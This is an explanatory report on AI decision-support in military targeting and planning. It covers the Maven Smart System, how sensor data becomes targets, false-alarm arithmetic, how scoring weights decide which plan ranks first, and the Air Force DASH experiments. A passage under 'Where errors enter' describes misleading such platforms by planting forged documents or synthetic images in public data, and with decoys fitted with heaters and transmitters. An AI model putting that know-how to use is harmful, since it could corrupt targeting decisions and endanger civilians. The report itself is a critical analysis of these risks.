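# AI in battlefield management and strategic planning: the risks to human judgement in war

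## What are military decision-support systems, and which decisions do they reach?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, warnings or options to the person making a decision. Armed forces use it to pick out vehicles in drone footage, rank possible targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. In one prominent example, the US military combines intelligence, targeting and command data on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. A person keeps the formal authority to use force or hold back, but researchers and lawyers disagree about how much control this gives them once software has sorted the evidence and drawn up the options.

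Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by whether their output is descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A map of the ships in an enemy harbour is descriptive, an estimate that the ships will sail tonight is predictive, and a proposal to sink the largest one first is prescriptive. Many products combine all three. The researchers also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software improves the decision.

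### Advice and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are not new. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, give the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick a particular vessel out of a group. A decision-support system might put the same vessel at the top of a list on an officer's screen, but nothing would happen until the officer acted. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, make the same distinction. They count only cases in which a human uses AI to make a decision, and leave out missile guidance and the control of drone swarms. A system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve an action before it happens.

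Wood and colleagues think advisory software has a problem of its own, rather than simply being a milder case of autonomous weapons. Their main worry about autonomous weapons is whether the machine is reliable. With software that recommends targets, they also worry that people will hand over the hard thinking about whom to kill while keeping the decision in name. Armed forces are likely to use advisory software alongside weapons with autonomous functions.

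According to an essay on the website E-International Relations (2022), the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) has wanted automated help for commanders since at least the 1960s. The decision-support systems of the 1970s used decision trees and hand-written rules, so the same input always gave the same output, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative set out to build AI that would help commanders make sense of a battle. Later systems used machine learning, in which developers train a program to find patterns in large numbers of examples. The most recent addition is large language models, which learn from text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports or plans. Machine-learning systems can handle far more varied material than rule-based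 systems could, but it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output.

### One decision at three levels

Military writers divide war into three levels. Suppose that a government at war is thinking of closing a strait to enemy shipping.

At the strategic level, leaders choose the aims of the war and the means to reach them. Ministers have to ask whether closing the strait would bring the enemy to terms and whether neutral countries would tolerate the lost trade. They also have to consider escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the conflict's intensity or scope, which could happen if the enemy's allies joined in. Software can give early warning or simulate how an adversary might respond. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues had found few details of such uses, and most of the cases they could document were at lower levels of decision-making.

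At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns. Once ministers have approved the closure of a strait, for example, a commander must work out how to close it and keep it closed. The commander could use mines, submarines or aircraft, and may first have to disable the enemy's coastal radars. Much of the software used at this level performs data fusion, combining reports from several sensors and databases into one account of what is where. It can also flag unusual ship movements and propose targets in order of priority.

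Tactical decisions are about how to fight individual engagements. If a vessel leaves port without lights at two in the morning, somebody has to judge whether it is the ammunition ship or a trawler, which aircraft could reach it, and what a missile would do to a ferry a mile away. Software can supply the vessel's position, suggest a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.

Decisions at one level can cause problems at the levels above and below it. A crew may hit the ship it aimed at and still draw a neutral state into the conflict because that state's sailors were aboard. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, addresses this danger by classing a target as "sensitive" if the likely effects of striking it on civilians, property or the environment cross a threshold for notifying national authorities. The category can also cover strikes with harmful political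 consequences. Where software estimates civilian harm, an error in the estimate can therefore change who makes the decision as well as what they decide.

### What a staff does

Commanders do this with the help of a staff. According to the US Army manual *ADP 5-0* (2012), the staff's job includes "assist[ing] commanders with understanding situations" and with making and carrying out decisions. The staff first analyses the mission, then develops candidate plans, called courses of action. For the strait, one course of action might be to mine the channel, another to station submarines at its mouth, and a third to strike the ports from which the enemy's ships sail. The staff tests each against what the enemy might do, usually in a wargame. The commander approves one, and the staff turns it into orders.

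In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) presents the US Army's version of this sequence as a way for commanders and staffs to think critically and creatively about a problem. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from exercises and operations, warns in a planning handbook that early mistakes cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. If the first analysis puts the enemy's minesweepers in the wrong harbour, every course of action will be based on that error.

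Military staffs plan under time pressure. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a US Army paper on large-scale combat operations, describes the staff of a division, a formation of roughly ten thousand soldiers or more. One cell controls the current fight, another refines the plan for the next, and a third plans the fight beyond that. The planning steps become daily meetings, and the staff keeps revising the plan. With all nine of its authorised posts filled, the long-range cell needs about two days to complete the whole process. Harrell reports that staffs in exercises tend to skip the analysis between developing a course of action and targeting. Software that could draft or test a plan in minutes would appeal to these staffs, but it would also enter a process where human checking is already limited.

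Staffs also prepare some decisions in advance. In US Army doctrine, a "decision point" is a time and place at which the commander expects to make a key choice about a course of action. According to E-International Relations, the staff lists these points in a matrix, essentially a spreadsheet, that links events to responses. For example, if the enemy's minesweepers leave harbour, the commander considers sending in the reserve submarines. In the confusion of battle, it is hard to tell whether the triggering event has happened. A program that monitors incoming reports and flags the event would, in effect, be prompting the commander to decide.

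### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding and identifying a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. The U.S. Air Force follows the six phases of U.S. joint doctrine, which the table applies to the strait. The last column draws on uses listed by Probasco et al., Nadibaidze et al. and Wood et al. Some of these uses are in service and others are still proposals.

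| Phase | What people do | What software can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and intent | The commander sets the aim: no enemy supply ship gets through for sixty days | Simulations of the enemy's response |
| Target development and prioritisation | Analysts study the supply fleet, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets | Detection of ships, alerts about odd movements, proposed targets and rankings |
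| Capabilities analysis | Planners compare ways of stopping each ship | Pairings of weapon and target, estimates of damage and civilian harm |
| Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves all or part of the list, and the staff assigns forces | Suggested allocation of aircraft and sensors |
| Mission planning and execution | Units check the target data, plan the mission and attack | Routes, live positions |
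| Assessment | Analysts judge whether the strike worked and whether supplies are still arriving | Detection of changes in imagery |

In the second phase, specialists from the wider intelligence community vet the evidence behind a target. Others then validate the target by checking whether it still matters and whether an attack would comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions. A target joins a list only after these checks, and some places go on a no-strike list instead. The commander sees the ranked targets two phases later.

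That is deliberate targeting, which is used when there is time to plan. When a target turns up too late for the plan, as the unlit ship does, forces use a shorter sequence called dynamic targeting. The steps in NATO's doctrine (2016) are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In a formal note to that doctrine, Italy placed positive identification, which means confirming that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, in the "fix" step. A program that classifies ships would also be used in this step, and the people checking its answer may have only minutes.

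Both kinds of targeting should serve an objective. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a target matters only to the extent that it helps the enemy do something that must be stopped. When targeting isn't tied to the commander's aims, it becomes what the doctrine calls "target servicing", matching available weapons to available targets. Software that finds targets faster makes this mistake easier to make. For example, a force could correctly identify and sink forty small boats in a week without stopping the enemy's ammunition supply, because the enemy had sent it by rail instead.

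### Where a decision takes shape

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making in conflict as a loop of four phases. People observe by gathering information, orient themselves by working out what it means, decide, and act, then repeat the process as events change. The loop applies both to a pilot over the strait and to the ministers who ordered the strait closed. According to Wood and colleagues, software contributes mainly to the first two phases, by sifting raw intelligence and building a picture of the situation. It can then generate and rank options for the decision phase. Armed forces want this software largely because they hope to go through the loop faster.

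Approval comes late in that sequence, so the central worry about decision-support systems is that they can shape a decision before anyone approves it, by choosing what information people see, how it is ranked and which options they get. The essay in E-International Relations argues that a decision is the output of a process rather than a single moment. It compares this to cooking, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dish, whoever eats it.

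In a hypothetical case, sensors report 300 vessels near the strait. Software sets aside 240 as fishing boats and ferries, scores the other 60 and shows the commander the ten with the highest scores. The commander rejects two and approves eight. Formally, a human decided on every strike, but the commander never considered 290 of the vessels and may not know how the scoring works. If one of the ten is actually a ferry, the commander can still reject it, provided that someone has a reason to doubt the entry. If the ammunition ship is among the 240, rejecting targets can't correct the error, because the commander never sees that ship.

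A decision-support system may also leave out options it was not built to consider. The U.S. Air Force advises its planners to think beyond weapons, and suggests that a commander who wants to keep an enemy from getting satellite images before the fighting starts might have someone buy them up. A program built to pair missiles with ground stations would not produce that option.

Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. A commander may respond differently to a ship marked in red with a score of 92 than to the note "probably the supply ship, but two sources disagree", even if both rest on the same evidence. Another danger is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Most targeting work also comes before the commander's decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite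 an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of it.

The rival view is that a person who can refuse a system's advice remains in control. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a similar view as the working assumption behind these systems, and the power to refuse is more than a formality. Commanders have never read the raw evidence themselves. Staff officers have always chosen which ships to mention at a briefing, and nobody concludes that those officers are in command. A commander can ask to see the 240 discarded contacts, demand a second source or send the staff away to think again. The targeting cycle also has checks before and after the commander's approval.

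Probasco and colleagues give another reason to think that people will keep a real part in military decisions, which is that more data cannot remove all uncertainty. Tossing a coin thousands of times reveals the odds very precisely, but not how the next toss will land. The enemy's next move is partly uncertain in the same way, so somebody still has to exercise judgement.

That argument shows that there is something left to judge, but not that the person at the screen will judge it. Nadibaidze and colleagues report concerns that in fast-moving fights people may approve the software's output without scrutiny. The comparison with the captain also has a limit. A commander can ask a captain why one ship is on the list and another is not, and over several months learns when to trust the answer. Whether software allows the same depends on how developers build it and how much time users have to question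 it. The disagreement is then largely a factual one about whether officers with a ranked list and a few minutes notice when the list is wrong, and what they do if they notice.

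## How does sensor data become a picture of the battlefield?

Before an officer can accept or reject an entry on a target list, sensors have to record the object, and software and analysts have to work out what it is. In the US military, much of this work now happens on the Maven Smart System. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

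The first versions were poor. Algorithms that the team tested in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from the same book that the special operators who received the software disconnected it. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022, the corps used it to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, up to 267 in a day.

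"Maven" can mean either the models that detect objects in images or the platform that combines those detections with other data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took charge of the models in 2023. Published accuracy figures are mostly for the models, while figures on users and speed are mostly for the platform.

### From a photograph to a target

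Suppose the enemy in the war over the strait has parked a lorry carrying anti-ship missiles beside a barn near the coast. A satellite photographs the farm at noon. Another satellite scans it with radar, which works through cloud, and an aircraft picks up a short radio transmission from somewhere nearby. An old database lists the barn as a grain store. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.

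Many of these sources have their own data formats, so engineers must convert the data before anyone can see it on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, recalled that before software existed to do this, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

A computer-vision model then searches the photograph. Developers have trained it on perhaps 10,000 pictures in which people labelled the launchers, and it picks out similar patterns of pixels. The lorry takes up very little of the image. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view at an airport passport check, while the objects NGA looks for fill about 0.02 per cent.

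A detector of this kind typically draws a box around the lorry, attaches a label such as "missile launcher" and gives a confidence score, for example 0.8. That score means the label has an 80 per cent chance of being right only if developers have tested the model in similar conditions and found that about four in five labels with that score were correct. Somebody also has to set the minimum score a detection needs before analysts see it. If the minimum is low, analysts see more of the real launchers but also more false alarms.

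The model can also compare images taken at different times. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from a US technology-policy group, identifies two proven uses of computer vision. One is finding changes across a wide area, such as new tyre tracks leading to the barn. The other is following an object as it moves, so that analysts know whether Tuesday's lorry is the one they saw on Monday.

The next step is to match signals that came from the same object. The radar return and the radio transmission might both come from the lorry, or the transmission might come from a police car on the coast road. Software can compare positions, times and types of signal, but the match is an inference. A mistake can combine a harmless lorry and a military radio into one convincing target, or put the same launcher on the map twice.

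An analyst checks the result. Maven puts a yellow box around a potential target and marks friendly forces and places on the no-strike list in blue. The analyst can confirm or correct the label, and NGA wants to feed more of these corrections back into its models. Once the analyst confirms the launcher, it appears on a map that staff in different headquarters share. Maven restricts data according to each user's role and security clearance (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*), so these staff may not all see the same evidence for the launcher.

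According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can then have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The platform also proposes which aircraft or artillery unit should attack, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. The rank reflects how much a target would matter if it has been identified correctly, so a high rank isn't evidence that the object beside the barn is a launcher.

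Finally, someone nominates the launcher as a target and sends the nomination to the people who can approve a strike. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise in which the corps used Maven's algorithms to detect training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. Soldiers in its fusion cell, where the different sources come together, sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. They also passed one target through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live weapons in North Carolina. The corps showed that it could complete its review of sensitive targets within two hours.

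AI can label a vehicle correctly without identifying who is inside it. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

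The same speed can protect civilians. On another occasion, when US forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. The software detected the shepherd in less than a second when the Maven team later ran it on the video. It is unknown whether such cases outnumber the others. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but a rise in deaths after the software arrived isn't enough to determine how much the software contributed.

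### What the language models add

Computer vision draws boxes around objects in images and labels them. Large language models let people ask about these detections in ordinary English and combine them with written reports. An analyst might ask which launchers have moved since Tuesday and whether any intercepted message mentions them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that a language model can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time.

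In Maven, the models run through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes tools that let users analyse uploaded documents, build assistants with access to their organisation's own data, and create new functions without writing code. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. The models can also go beyond describing what is on the map and suggest courses of action.

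Officials put the volume of text at about 6 million pages a day, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes a tool that the US military's transport command built inside Maven. The tool summarises the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff time.

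An NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. These figures measure how many targets the system can process and don't show how many are correct.

Anthropic's Claude was the first model in this role. In 2026, the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these models would become available in Maven. The change matters to users because a new model can leave out or misread different things, even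 if the screen looks the same.

### Adoption, and what speed measures

In a letter on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. NGA's detection work already had this status. According to GovConWire's *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record*, Feinberg also moved oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir.

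Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A licence that took effect on 1 October opened the platform to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. It is also extending Maven to supply chains, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief. An error in a shared record can therefore reach many more offices than it could when Maven was a tool for imagery analysts.

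The best-known evidence of Maven's value comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that, with Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that military experts widely regard as the most efficient in US history. This is a large gain, even with some uncertainty about the comparison. However, the corps achieved it in exercises against practice targets, and Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the corps measured performance.

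Some of the work has also moved to the companies that supply the software and the people who label the training images. At least 21 companies supplied software and AI for the exercises. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* includes a report that the agency planned to seek more than $700 million worth of labelling work.

Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That would be enough time to look at a box on a screen, but often too little to trace the source of the record behind it.

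Maven began in the Pentagon's intelligence office and has run largely on classified networks. Ukraine's Delta, which began with the country's military volunteers, also puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared digital map, but troops can open it on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones. This design makes it easier for a frontline soldier to add or correct a sighting. NATO bought its own version of Maven in spring 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. That version must also work among allies who do not share all their intelligence with one another, a problem a national system can largely avoid.

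### How accurate are the detectors?

In tests published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. These figures may not reflect Maven's accuracy today, because developers have had time to improve the models. NGA's public account lists improving the models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the ways Maven has helped commanders, but it gives no newer percentages.

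Performance depends so much on the setting that one overall percentage would be of limited use. Manson's book describes models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against thick jungle than they had against Afghanistan's dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there.

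Retraining the software on local data can help a great deal. UAS Vision reported that in an early trial in the Middle East, it went from about 60 to about 80 per cent correct in just over a week, after a handful of updates. But a force may not have suitable local data when a war starts somewhere new.

SCSP nevertheless calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, is more cautious, arguing that algorithms can examine more objects than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. The published Maven results fit this view better. A model can be useful for searching thousands of images that nobody would otherwise open, yet too unreliable to identify a target without other evidence. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, adds that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate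 its algorithms will be and how well they will work in new conditions. If so, a commander entering a new theatre may have to learn a model's error rate during the fighting.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector finds nearly every military object, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a stretch of coast contains 10,000 objects of roughly the right size, 100 of them military, and a detector finds 90 per cent of the military objects but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Maven.

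The detector correctly flags 90 military objects. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 585 flags, only about 15 per cent are right. False alarms outnumber correct flags, even though the detector finds most military objects, because civilian objects are far more common.

Now suppose a second, equally accurate source examines the same objects, and its errors are independent of the first's. If analysts keep only the objects that both sources flag, 81 military objects and about 25 civilian ones remain, so about 77 per cent of the flags are correct. The gain depends on that independence, as the table shows.

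| Evidence required | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Military objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Two independent sources agree | 81 | about 25 | 77% | 19 |
| Two sources agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | about 260 | 24% | 19 |
| The second source repeats all of the first one's results | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |

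The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Before any detection, the odds that an object is military are 1 to 99. The detector flags 90 per cent of military objects and 5 per cent of civilian ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely for a military object. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 per cent. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent. A copied flag adds no information, so the odds don't change.

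This supports Whitworth's preference for several overlapping sources, but the sources also need to be independent. Two models trained on the same pictures may both mistake a water tanker for a launcher, and two databases may agree because an analyst copied an entry from one to the other ten years ago. An independent check is more likely to come from a different kind of evidence, such as a radio signal or a person who has seen the vehicle. Requiring agreement also means that the staff miss 19 military objects instead of 10. If each missed object is a launcher that could sink a ship, a commander may reasonably prefer to investigate more false alarms.

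The result also depends on how many of the objects are military. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were, as might be the case around a large base, the same single detector would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Over a town with only 10 military objects, it would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. Officers who learn to trust the detector around bases could therefore be badly misled over towns, where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

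*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 50 square kilometres would leave analysts with 500 false detections to find and remove.

### Where errors enter

Some errors are in the records before a sensor collects anything new. A database may list a building as a barracks years after the army has left. US maps did not show that a school in Minab, Iran, no longer belonged to a military base, according to a preliminary assessment that Klare cites. A new satellite image may not expose this kind of mistake, because it can confirm that a building stands at the recorded coordinates without showing who uses it now.

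Other information never reaches the platform. A hospital's location might be in an aid agency's files but missing from the military's no-strike list. When Maven's developers tried to build a model to find submarines, they learned that the navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. An area may therefore look empty on the map only because nobody has connected the relevant data to the platform.

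Connecting more data also creates risks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components for Iran. The system had access to intercepted signals and public data. An enemy who knows that a platform uses public sources can also plant forged documents or synthetic images there.

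Physical decoys exploit the same weakness. In 2022, Ukraine set out wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at them. A detector can work as designed and still mistake a good copy for a real launcher, because the copy matches its training images. If the enemy adds a heater and a radio transmitter, infrared and signals data may seem to confirm the image independently, although all three come from the same decoy.

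Changes in the weather can make a model perform worse without stopping it from running. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as conditions changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because the developers took part in the exercises and updated the software in 90-day cycles. A unit without that support might notice only that the map showed fewer launchers on a snowy morning, and conclude that the enemy had moved them.

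Doubts can also disappear as information moves up the chain of command. Suppose the analyst who checks the lorry by the barn writes "possible launcher, partly under trees, one image". On the shared map it becomes a launcher symbol. That evening, the general reads in a summary that there are four launchers on the coast. Nobody has lied, but the general can't tell that one of the four is based on a single photograph of a partly hidden vehicle.

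A language model can make the same omission when it shortens a long report, and readers of the summary may never open the original. Whitworth said in September 2025 that Maven would begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. Maven would need to include the source, age and uncertainty of each item in these reports, along with the conclusion.

NGA has begun to record the limits of its models more formally in a standard "model card", a document that typically covers what a model is for and how well it has performed in tests. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Users can learn from a card that a detector does badly in snow, but not why it flagged a particular lorry. An Army artillery targeter told Manson that scepticism about Maven had given way to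 clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little information about why the software had chosen them.

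## Can AI plan a military operation?

Software can already draft parts of a military plan much faster than people can. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, AI tools produced tactical plans in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. The best tool also produced a higher share of workable plans than the humans did. But the experiment covered only one step of planning, and people had prepared the data for the software. Someone must also decide what a plan is for and what losses are acceptable, and planning software often needs those decisions expressed as numbers.

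### From an aim to a ranked list

Planning software starts with an aim, a list of available forces and some limits. In the war over the strait, the aim might be to stop enemy supply ships for sixty days. The list would give the range, fuel and weapons of each submarine and aircraft. The limits might require every aircraft to land with fuel to spare and forbid any missile from passing within a mile of a ferry route.

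The program then generates options. A search program builds plans step by step and drops any that break a limit. An optimisation program looks for the combination of forces that scores best on a formula. A language model drafts a plan in words, drawing on documents the staff supply. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system of this last kind.

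NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration in which an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to a suspected armoured battalion. The chatbot suggests an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst can send these options to a commander. Once someone chooses a plan, the software works out routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

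The US Air Force divides tactical planning into smaller jobs. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one tool that recommends what a force could do about a target, a second that ranks the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third that adds the support the best choices need. For the unlit ship in the strait, the first tool might suggest sinking it, following it or jamming its radio. The second might rank a bomber above a submarine for sinking it, and the third would add a refuelling aircraft and a drone to watch the ship.

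The software can then simulate each plan many times, varying the weather and the enemy's response. If a plan stops the supply ships in 700 of 1,000 runs, the program might give it a 70 per cent chance of success. But that figure is only as accurate as the simulation. If its designers left out the enemy's railway, more runs would not show that ammunition could still arrive by rail.

### How the weights choose the winner

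To rank plans, a program has to combine several scores into one. The table shows invented scores for the three plans for the strait, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Each of the last three columns shows a total in which one aim counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each.

| Plan | Speed | Safety of own forces | Safety of civilians | Total, speed first | Total, own forces first | Total, civilians first |
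|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the ports | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mine the channel | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Station submarines | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The columns compare the same plans against the same enemy but weight the priorities differently. When speed comes first, the port strike scores highest, with 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6. Mining scores highest when the safety of the force comes first, and the submarines score highest when civilians come first.

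Even a small change in the weights can change which plan scores higher. Suppose the two safety scores split equally the weight not given to speed. If speed counts for 45 per cent, mining beats the port strike by 6.0 to 5.7. At 55 per cent, the port strike wins by 6.3 to 6.0. It is hard to imagine a general being able to justify choosing one of these weights over the other.

The scores themselves depend on assumptions. With equal weights, mining ranks first with 6.0, ahead of the submarines with 5.7. But suppose mining's civilian score of 4 is based on the assumption that ferries will stay in port after a warning. If they sail anyway and that score falls to 1, mining's total drops to 5.0 and the submarines rank first. A commander who sees only the totals can't tell that the ranking depends on whether the ferries sail.

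If the commander sets a limit that rules out any plan with a civilian score below 3, the port strike is excluded, however fast it is. If civilian safety is only a weight, enough speed can offset a great deal of harm to civilians.

So somebody has to choose the weights and decide which concerns become limits. Commanders usually state their wishes in a short written statement called the commander's intent, where they might ask for speed "with the least possible harm to civilians". Turning that into weights of 60 and 20 is a judgement about the war. A programmer may have made it months earlier, or a staff officer may make it on the day. A language model can rank plans without explicit weights, so there may be no number for the commander to question.

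Gallitelli warns against relying too heavily on such numbers and gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War. McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. The count was easy to tabulate but a poor guide to whether the United States was winning.

### The Air Force's experiments

Some of the most detailed public evidence on planning software comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force ran three of these two-week experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In each one, developers built tools for a single task in battle management, which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force then compared the results with those of people working unaided.

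The first experiment took place in April with US and Canadian personnel, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that the tools made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. The Air Force's statements show that the next two experiments involved different tasks, but their results are easy to confuse because officials have called the output of both "courses of action".

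| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for identified targets | Draft complete tactical courses of action |
| People | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | Ten options in about eight seconds | Under one minute |
| Quality | Error rates similar to people's | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

In DASH 2, six companies and an Air Force team built software to rank the weapons that could destroy a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that they tested it in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside its users. This trial produced the best-known figure from the series: two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management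 speed and accuracy*. Each "solution" was a choice of weapon, sometimes with supporting aircraft, not a plan for a whole operation.

Officials have also given different figures for speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind DASH, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Based on the times Major General Robert Claude gave reporters (see table), the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option. Neither statement explains the gap. Ohlund may have been averaging over all the tools, while Claude may have been describing one of the fastest.

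Claude also said that some of the options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example in which the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. These errors are compatible with Henley's report that the software was about as accurate as people, who also make mistakes. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

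Subtle errors take a long time to find. If a system produced 6,000 options in an hour, an officer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to check them. In practice, the officer would look only at the few ranked highest, so the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

DASH 3 came closer to what a staff does. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, surveillance and jamming. The tools had to combine these elements while allowing for fuel, time and routes. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven teams of developers. One American lieutenant called some of the output "80% solutions", useful as a starting point for people to improve.

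### What the 97 per cent measured

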